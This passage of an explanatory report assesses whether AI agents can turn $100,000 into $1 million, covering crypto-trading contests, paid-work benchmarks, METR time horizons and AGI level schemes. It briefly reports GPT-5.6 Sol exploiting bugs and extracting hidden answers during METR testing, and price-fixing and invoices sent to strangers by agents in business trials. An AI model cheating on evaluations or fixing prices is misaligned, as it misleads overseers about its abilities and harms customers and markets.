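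Suleyman's 2023 proposal was for an agent to sell physical goods on a site like Amazon, which none of these agents did. Amazon already has millions of shoppers searching for products, while the owner of a new website has to attract every visitor. The failures may therefore make his original test look harder than it is. But a listing on a busy site doesn't guarantee attention. GutCheck was on the App Store and had only 61 users there.

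### Alpha Arena

Trading requires no customers, because an exchange always has someone to trade with. In the autumn of 2025 Nof1, an AI laboratory that studies financial markets, gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models worked from numerical data alone and that no human intervened. The models traded perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a coin's price without owning it, often with borrowed money.

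The first round ran from 18 October to 3 November. The balances below come from ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which took them from Nof1's founder, Jay Zhang. The last column gives the returns reported in Claw Times.

| Model | Final balance | Return on $10,000 | Return in the second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 | +5% | +5% |
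| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | −57% |
| Grok | $4,208 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | −62% |

The reports list the same winners but differ on the size of the losses and on whether Gemini beat Grok, which may be because they used balances from different times. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives GPT-5's loss as 63%, close to the second report's figure. Zhang said after the next round that anyone could verify all the trades, but being able to check the trades isn't the same as having an audited final account.

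The ranking also depended on when the round began and ended. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained*, written partway through, shows DeepSeek up 46% and GPT-5 down 75%. Based on the balances in the table, DeepSeek then lost 28% of its money by the end and GPT-5 gained 65%, so GPT-5 would have looked like a very good trader in a contest that covered only those last days.

A second round, called season 1.5, consisted of four competitions over two weeks and ended in early December. According to ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament*, Grok 4.20 won with an average gain of 12%, having entered as an unnamed "mystery model". GPT-5.1 came second and Gemini 3 third. All three belonged to model families that had lost heavily in the autumn.

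Most of the models were newer versions, so their rise could be due to real improvement. This can't explain the losses of Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3.1, which were the top two in the first round and entered again. Shortly after the second round, Aigazine listed both at just under $6,000, a loss of about 40%. Even GPT-5.1, in second place, was down to $8,912.

Qwen3 Max would have turned $100,000 into $1 million in about six months if it had kept up its first-round pace. But it lost money in the second round, and $10,000 invested with it through both rounds would have shrunk to about $7,300.

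### How little two weeks can show

Investors often judge traders by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns (how widely they vary). A trader with a Sharpe ratio of *S* who trades for *T* years can expect a result of roughly this strength:

*t* = *S* × √*T*

Here *t* is the number of standard errors between the trader's average return and that of a trader with no skill. Researchers usually want *t* to be about 2 before they rule out luck. A trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is good, needs four years to reach a *t* of 2. The first round of Alpha Arena lasted 16 days, or 0.044 years, so the same trader could expect a *t* of only 0.21 and would make a profit in about 58% of 16-day contests, compared with about 50% for a trader with no skill.

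Borrowing magnifies gains and losses without making the results more informative. If a coin's price typically moves by 50% in a year, it typically moves by about 10% in 16 days. A trader who borrows enough to hold coins worth five times their own money could easily gain or lose half of that money by chance over that period.

The best evidence of Grok 4.20's skill is that it made money in all four competitions. An unskilled trader with an even chance of making money in each would do this about 6% of the time. But at least six models took part, and the chance that at least one of six unskilled traders would do it is 32%. The four competitions also took place within the same two weeks, so one lucky guess about the market could have made money in all of them.

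Even a short trading record can show that an agent trades too often. Gemini made 238 trades in 17 days and lost much of its money to fees, according to Claw Times. If each trade cost 0.1% of the account, 238 trades would use up about 21% of it. An agent with fees that high has to predict prices very well just to break even.

### Claims of larger sums

The stakes in these online trials ranged from $100 to $10,000. Andon's boutique started with the full $100,000, but it had a physical shop and lost money. Diamandis's claim that Truth Terminal passed the test is still the best known. The chatbot's cryptocurrency wallet grew from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

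Truth Terminal multiplied its stake by more than 20, which is slightly harder to explain by luck alone than a tenfold gain would be. But many people and programs have promoted joke coins, and nobody chose Truth Terminal as the test case in advance. Diamandis picked it after its coin had risen.

The chatbot's posts on X helped attract buyers, so it did more than a trading program does. Public records can show what a cryptocurrency wallet holds. But to credit the chatbot with the whole gain, an auditor would need other evidence to establish who created the coin, whether a person chose or edited the posts, and how many buyers came because of press coverage of an AI with a fortune.

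The $1 million may also have been worth less than it appeared. Many joke coins trade in automated pools that hold both coins and dollars and keep the product of the two amounts constant. If someone holds as many coins as the pool does and sells them all, the pool ends up with twice as many coins and half as many dollars, so the seller gets half of what the coins were worth at the quoted price.

An agent can also control a large sum without having earned it. Claw Times describes an AI agent that made a $441,000 error with real funds and had no way to recover them. An agent's owner could put $1 million in its account, so a screenshot of the balance is little evidence of earnings without a record of where the money came from.

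## Benchmarks of paid work

Most of the agents that ran online businesses never found a customer, so their sales are poor evidence of how well they can work. Several research groups avoid this problem by giving models the kind of work that clients and employers already pay people to do. One of their benchmarks, SWE-Lancer, consists of freelance programming jobs worth $1 million in total, the same amount as Suleyman's target. But a model could complete all of them without being paid or having to find clients.

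| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Judge | Pay attached | First best result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Over 1,400 freelance programming jobs | Software tests, or the original manager's choice | $50 to $32,000 a job | Under half | 66.3% (GPT-5.1 Codex) |
| GDPval | 1,320 tasks written by professionals | Experts comparing unlabelled work | Estimated hours × median wage | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 74% (GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026) |
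| Remote Labor Index | 240 projects, mostly freelance | People deciding whether a client would accept the work | $143,991 in total | 2.5% | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |

### Programming jobs

OpenAI took the SWE-Lancer tasks from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. According to LLM Stats' *SWE-Lancer*, the tasks range from $50 bug fixes to $32,000 features. For engineering tasks, end-to-end tests run the finished program to check that it works. For managerial tasks, the benchmark compares the model's decision with the original engineering manager's.

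The best models failed most of the tasks at first, according to *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (2025). On LLM Stats' leaderboard, which lists only four models, GPT-4o scores 32.6% and GPT-5.1 Codex 66.3%. GPT-5.3-Codex has since reached 81.4% on the engineering jobs in one subset, but that score isn't comparable with one on the whole benchmark.

A model that scores 66.3% hasn't necessarily done $663,000 of work, because one $32,000 feature is worth as much as 640 of the cheapest bug fixes. METR (2026), a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, mentions in a note on the limits of its own methods that OpenAI found no correlation between a task's pay and a model's success rate. The note's author doesn't know why. Clients may pay more because work is urgent or tedious, and neither would make it harder for an AI.

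The dollar totals need checking. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* introduces a similar benchmark of just over 1,100 tasks with an average price of about $306. It gives the total as roughly $1.6 million, but multiplying the number of tasks by the average price gives about $340,000.

### Work compared with an expert's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, goes beyond programming to cover 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. The average task takes an expert seven hours.

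The researchers price a task by multiplying its estimated hours by the occupation's median hourly wage. A seven-hour task in a job that pays $40 an hour would be priced at $280. That figure is the cost of the labour to an employer, and the result could be worth far more than that to a business or worth nothing at all.

To score a model, experts in the same occupation compare its work with a professional's without being told which is which. In the original trial, each model tried 220 of the tasks three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The experts could sometimes guess which work was the model's, since Grok's work occasionally included its name. They agreed with each other only 71% of the time.

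*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) breaks GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% score down into 60% wins and 14% ties. Two equally good workers who tied that often would each score 57%, so the model was well ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

That is a remarkable result, but the model gets everything it needs in the prompt and the attached files. In an office, working out what the boss wants can be a large part of the job. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. Brand and Burnham add that about 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier to write after that period has ended.

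### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) is much harder. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the clients' briefs and the files the freelancers had worked from. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans and jewellery designs. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

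Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. They agree with each other more than 94% of the time. The researchers tried detailed checklists first, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

The best score has risen from 6 accepted projects out of 240 to 38, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives the newer score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Some of the improvement is due to the harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first models had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Models now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier upgrade of this kind, so much of the improvement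 is probably due to the newer models.

Human judging is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no textures. A judge has to open the 3D file and look at it to catch this. An agent that sold such work on its own would also need to catch these flaws.

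### What accepted work costs

An agent paid only for accepted projects would have to cover the cost of the rejected ones. If the projects Fable 5 completed were of average value, it would earn an average of 15.8% of $633, or about $100, per attempt. The Center for AI Safety let it spend up to $150 per attempt. Most attempts finish below that limit, so Fable 5 might make a small profit or a loss, before paying anyone to check the work or find the clients.

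Mazeika and colleagues define autoflation as the percentage by which AI would reduce the total cost of all the projects. For each project, they take the cheapest version that meets the standard, whether a person or an AI produced it. The measure leaves out money spent on failed AI attempts, as if the client knew beforehand which projects the AI could do.

At $633 a project, an agent with no costs would need 1,423 accepted projects to make the $900,000 that Suleyman's target requires. At Fable 5's success rate, that means about 9,000 attempts, which would cost $1.35 million if each used the full $150.

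METR has tried to compare AI and human costs more directly. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a person gets more improvement for the money than an AI does. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models could spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest gain, about 1.5%, which would have cost around $3,750 in human work. METR considers the human estimate very uncertain, and a speed contest is not a typical business, but a similar comparison for advertising or product design would be very useful.

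### METR's time horizon

METR is better known for measuring task difficulty in hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times, then runs the AI agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

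*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. If *β* is 1, it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter of that length. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls more useful for deciding how much work to give an agent without checking it.

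The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is how long a task would take a person who is new to the project, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-4's horizon was four minutes. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its task set to 228 in January, but only five of those tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

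Even below that limit, the numbers are uncertain. METR (2026) estimates that errors in the human times may have inflated the best models' horizons, and that correcting them might reduce the horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

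On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), so the 16-hour warning applies to the earlier set. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful.

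Time horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) finds that on METR's software tasks, the time a task takes people is a fairly good guide to how difficult an AI will find it. It is no guide on the RLI, where models do at least as well on projects that took people longer, perhaps because they can produce a lot of digital art or code in minutes but struggle to transcribe a short piece of music. Nobody can therefore convert a time horizon into the number of months an agent could run a shop.

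### What the fixed tasks control, and what they leave out

Andon has only one boutique, but on the RLI every model gets the same 240 projects, and a professional has already completed each one. That is enough projects to judge which differences between models are likely to be luck. Fable 5 completed 38 projects and Opus 4.8 completed 20, a gap that chance would rarely produce. GPT-5.5 completed 15, five fewer than Opus 4.8, and that difference could easily be luck.

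The researchers had to choose tasks that allow such clean comparisons. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, as well as work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation (helping a website attract visitors from search engines). Bottleneck's agents needed to do exactly this kind of work well. GDPval also leaves out communication between people.

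Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of what its tasks lack. None of the tasks involves another independent agent, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. In a real business, a rival can cut its prices, and Luna couldn't spend the money it had used for stock on anything else. A benchmark also gives the agent a fresh start on every task, whereas Luna still had to deal with the candles it had bought.

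None of these benchmarks requires the agent to decide what business to be in. SWE-Lancer's managerial tasks come closest because the agent must make a decision, but someone else has already identified the question.

Evidence from real workplaces suggests that these omissions matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that models manage much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart implies, and that the gap is growing. He may be right about research, but that data doesn't cover shopkeeping either.

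### A hundred steps in a row

A model can also do very well on single tasks and still fail at a business made up of them. Suppose a business requires 100 steps, such as checking a supplier, setting a price and paying a bill, and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never repairs them, the chance that the whole business succeeds is:

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

This agent would score 98% on a benchmark of the separate steps, yet 87% of its businesses would fail. Its chance of success halves every 34 steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether success on METR's tasks declines in the same way. If it does, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would complete a 24-hour task 25% of the time and a 40-hour task 10% of the time.

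Repairing errors changes these figures enormously:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | Almost 0% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors can therefore run a business ten times as long as one that repairs none, with about the same chance of success. Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. On the RLI, the Center for AI Safety has a second agent criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The Center reports that this improves the results.

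The number of extra steps needed to repair an error depends on when the agent notices it. If the agent notices at once and only has to repeat that step, it needs about 102 steps on average to complete all 100. If every error forces it to start again from the beginning, it needs about 327. Some errors can't be repaired, such as paying a deposit to a supplier that then disappears.

Real errors aren't independent either. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only on the tasks with mixed results. An agent that can't get past a website's bot check will probably still fail on the hundredth try, so it needs another way to reach customers.

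Many steps in a business aren't strictly necessary, though, and a seller can survive a failed product if it has money left. Suppose each product has a 20% chance of selling well. An agent that spends its whole $100,000 on one product has a 20% chance of success. If it can test five products for $20,000 each, and their chances are independent, it has a 67% chance that at least one sells well.

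## Comparison with AGI levels based on intelligence and benchmarks

In his 2023 essay, Suleyman called it "as myopic as it is dangerous" to discuss only today's AI and AGI and miss the stage between them. Other people define the stages differently. Some rank AI by how well it does a wide range of tasks, or by its score on tests of cognitive ability or a very hard benchmark, while others also use money as a measure. They would disagree about whether an AI that made $1 million was anywhere near AGI.

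### Google DeepMind's levels

Two months after *The Coming Wave* came out, researchers at Google DeepMind published a scheme that deals with ACI directly. One of them, Shane Legg, had founded DeepMind with Suleyman. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) rates a system on its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and on its generality, meaning the range of tasks it does that well.

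An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. Expert systems reach the 90th percentile, Exceptional ones reach the 99th, and Superhuman ones outperform everyone. From Competent upwards, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's written English is measured against that of fluent, literate adults.

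Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is Exceptional but narrow. To count as general at a given level, a system has to reach it on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. In September 2023 the best chatbots wrote short essays at a Competent level but performed below that level on most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues classed them as Emerging AGI and put no system at a higher general level.

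Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale of six levels because the owner of a very capable system may still choose to use it as a tool. At the lowest level, a person works without AI. At the next four levels, the AI is in turn a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, and an expert that leads the work with human guidance. At the highest level, it is an agent that acts alone.

The scheme's main weakness is that nobody can yet apply it precisely. Morris and colleagues don't list the tasks that a general system must do, and they decline to set the share it must pass, though they expect it to be very high. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with defining autonomy's role exactly, but criticizes the lack of a procedure for revising the levels. They have already renamed one level from Virtuoso to Exceptional. That change was harmless, but changing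 the tasks could move a system up or down a level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a list of cognitive abilities that would partly make up for the missing task list, and says that existing measures lack robust comparisons with people.

Another criticism, which matters more for ACI, is that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) make this objection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* and propose five levels of generality instead, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains. An agent that can design a product, negotiate with a factory and run an advertising campaign isn't narrow in the way AlphaGo is, but it may still be far from doing most of what people can do.

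### What Morris and colleagues thought of ACI

Morris and colleagues assess ACI as one of nine existing definitions of AGI or something close to it. They like that the modern Turing test is a complex task with many steps that people value. They also think such tasks may be more realistic than many AI benchmarks, provided ACI covers more than making a million dollars. They compare the test with five challenges from the psychologist Gary Marcus, which include understanding a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs. Marcus's challenges require a much wider range of abilities than running one shop does.

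They object that the test is narrower than OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most valuable work. They also object that it targets only profit, which could encourage an AI to pursue money in ways people don't want. The second objection looks stronger now than in 2023, after the price-fixing in Andon's simulations and the $12,350 of invoices that Qwen sent to strangers.

A third objection follows from their principle that AGI should depend on what a system can do, not on whether anyone has deployed it. They raise it against OpenAI's definition, because legal or social obstacles may stop a capable system from earning anything. The objection applies at least as well to Suleyman's test, which requires actual sales. But some obstacles are a fair part of the task. When Mona opened a café without the identity app that Swedish businesses rely on, it showed an ability that a test without obstacles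 would not have measured. If a law banned AI from trading, however, a failure caused by the ban would not be evidence about the AI's ability.

Morris and colleagues place Suleyman's concept at Competent AGI, although he meant it to come before AGI. The placement fits badly with their own autonomy scale. They expect Competent AGI to make AI a good collaborator, and they don't expect fully autonomous agents to work well until Exceptional AGI. Suleyman's agent has to run a business for months with minimal oversight, which is about the expert level of autonomy that they associate with Expert AGI. An ACI could easily be highly autonomous and an expert seller, yet no better than an unskilled person at many other things. No single level describes such a system, though the scheme can describe each of these traits separately.

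### OpenAI's five stages

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had drawn up a scale of its own. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the stages:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can help with invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organization

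OpenAI's leaders told staff that the company was at the first stage and close to the second. Quartz reports that a Reasoner would match someone with a doctorate but no tools, and that an Agent could act on its user's behalf for several days.

ACI goes beyond the third stage, because Suleyman's agent has to work for months rather than days. It may also need some of the abilities of the fourth, since he wants it to design a product. A business with one product and no staff is still an organization, though a very small one, so an agent that ran one successfully could arguably be placed at the fifth. It could do this without inventing anything, for example by selling good garden chairs at a good price, so the last two stages are not a strict sequence. Running a shop is also much easier than running an airline, but the reported definitions don't specify how large or complicated the organization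 must be.

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, asked where AGI was on the scale. None of the five stages has that name, although OpenAI's mission is about AGI. Axios objected that "human-level problem solving" may be as hard to define as AGI. Axios also wrongly reported that neither OpenAI's scale nor Google's dealt with AI acting on its own. Morris and colleagues devote a whole scale to it, and OpenAI's third stage is at least a step in that direction.

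### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and depth of its cognitive abilities, with no requirement that it make money. The paper takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of statistical work on intelligence tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores all 100 is an AGI.

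| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

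Newer models would presumably score higher. The gap in long-term memory is the most relevant to business. In one memory test, an examiner tells the AI about several fictional people, gives it 48 hours' worth of other experience, and then asks about those people in a new session, where the AI can't use external tools. An AI that fails this test may also forget a supplier's terms or its own attendance policy, as Luna did.

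A business agent can get around this problem by keeping notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide weaknesses. One of their examples is a very long context window, which lets a model reread everything instead of learning it. They expect this to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated information, and Mona's repeated orders of gloves support that prediction. But the best models on Vending-Bench 2 last a simulated year with the help of notes and reminders. Suleyman has no reason to mark an agent down for using notes if they are good enough to keep a business running.

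The score also gives very little weight to some abilities a seller needs. Planning is worth one point out of 100, so an AI that cannot plan could score 99. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure human-level cognition and don't offer the score as a direct predictor of automation.

They also admit that the total can mislead. An AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights and the practice of testing each system only once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is a simple average and proposes a measure based on coherence. If we instead multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, GPT-5 would get zero, because one of its scores is zero.

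### Unfamiliar games and research mathematics

Other researchers test fewer abilities and make the tests much harder. ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it.

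ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to find out how efficiently people learn the games. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Participants weren't selected for skill at puzzles, so this is an easier standard than the one in Google DeepMind's scheme, which compares AI with skilled adults.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best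 result on the Standard harness.

OpenAI had already noticed how much these features mattered for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

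TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, which produced Sol's score, Astra scored 62.7%, still an eightfold improvement. For Suleyman's purposes, though, the higher score may be more relevant, because a business owner would give an agent the best software available.

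ARC Prize says that Astra's results aren't proof of AGI. Each game has fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A seller also has to explore and work out the rules, but customers may ignore an advert that worked last week. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter harness, which is impressive evidence that it can learn quickly, but the games don't test how well it could learn a market.

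FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, and its hardest set of problems is Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 and calls the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to separate better models from worse ones.

A model that can solve such problems is very good at mathematics, but little of that skill would help it choose a product or persuade a factory to lower its price. High benchmark scores don't guarantee good ordinary work either, as Epoch AI found when it tried a later version of Astra on its staff's tasks.

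### Valuable work and $100 billion

OpenAI's charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that some abilities have no clear market value, and that economic value might not capture all of intelligence. They place this definition at Exceptional AGI, two levels above ACI. That seems right, since an AI that could do most paid work better than people would be far more capable than one that could run a shop.

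For several years OpenAI also needed a definition of AGI for legal reasons. Its partnership with Microsoft, which began in 2019, gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's technology that would end when OpenAI achieved AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it.

In December 2024, The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to profits of about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's wording, which requires systems with the "ability to generate" those profits. But The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems would have to actually generate them, and also outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. If the ability was enough, somebody would have had to estimate profits that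 OpenAI hadn't yet made. If OpenAI had to make the money first, it might have had to wait many years, since it didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

An agent that makes $900,000 each time it passes Suleyman's test would have to pass about 111,000 times to reach the $100 billion threshold. The threshold also measures something different, because OpenAI's profits depend on its prices, its spending on data centres and the work of its human staff. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. This is a good objection to the $100 billion threshold, but it is weaker against Suleyman's test, because his agent has to design and sell the product itself, while an iPhone needs a company to do that.

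The clause didn't last. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI, and in February 2026 they said the contractual definition hadn't changed. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft would have a licence through 2032, and that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison took this phrase to mean that the clause had ended.

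The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports the end of the clause. It names OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon as the immediate trigger for the new deal, so the companies didn't necessarily drop the clause because they found the definition unworkable. But they replaced it with fixed dates, which are much harder to dispute.

### The schemes side by side

In the table, repeatability means how easily someone else could run the same test and get a comparable result. Gaming includes any way to get a good result without having the quality the scheme is supposed to detect.

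| Scheme | What it measures | Generality required | Autonomy required | Repeatability | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern Turing test | Money made from $100,000 | Low: one business is enough | High | Poor: slow, costly and dependent on the market | Fairly easy through many tries or hidden help |
| Levels of AGI | Skill compared with people, and range of tasks | High for any general level | None, with a separate scale | Poor until someone agrees on the tasks | Depends on the tasks |
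| OpenAI's five stages | The kind of work AI can do | Unclear | Some from the third stage | Poor: the reports describe no tests | Easy: OpenAI could declare a stage reached |
| Hendrycks score | Ten cognitive abilities | High | None | Fair: anyone can run the tests, but graders may differ | Possible by training on similar questions |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficient learning of new games | Low: one type of task | High within each game | Good if the harness is the same | Hard to fake, but easy to misreport |
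| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Advanced mathematics | None beyond mathematics | Low | Good | Hard unless problems leak |
| OpenAI's charter | Performance at most valuable work | Very high | High | Poor: no agreed list of work | Depends on who picks the work |
| $100 billion threshold | Profit, or the ability to make it | None from profit alone | None | Very poor: one company and one history | Hard with audited profits, easier with forecasts |

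The schemes that are easiest to repeat are mostly the least like ordinary business. Suleyman's test can't be repeated exactly because the agent would face different customers each time, whereas a laboratory can rerun ARC-AGI-3 with the same games.

### A T-shirt program and an isolated AGI

Suppose a company builds a program that can do nothing except sell printed T-shirts on Amazon. It finds popular slogans, pays a printer to make each shirt to order, sets the price and buys adverts. It turns $100,000 into $1 million in five months without help, and does so again the following year, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

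The program passes Suleyman's test, including stricter versions of it, but it isn't an ACI by Bhaskar and Suleyman's definition, which requires an AI to achieve a wide range of goals. This is a problem with construct validity, because the test can't distinguish a broadly capable agent from a machine built to pass it.

On Google DeepMind's scale, the program would be a narrow system with high autonomy. If few experienced sellers could match it, its performance would be Expert or Exceptional. It doesn't fit neatly into OpenAI's stages, since it takes actions like an Agent but can't solve general problems as a Reasoner can. It would score close to zero on the ten cognitive abilities, and zero on ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath. It would also fail OpenAI's charter definition because it does only one kind of valuable work. Its $900,000 profit is 0.0009% of $100 billion.

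Suppose a laboratory builds a system that matches a well-educated adult in all ten abilities and learns new skills as quickly as people do. The laboratory keeps it on an isolated computer, where it answers researchers' questions but can't buy, sell or send anything.

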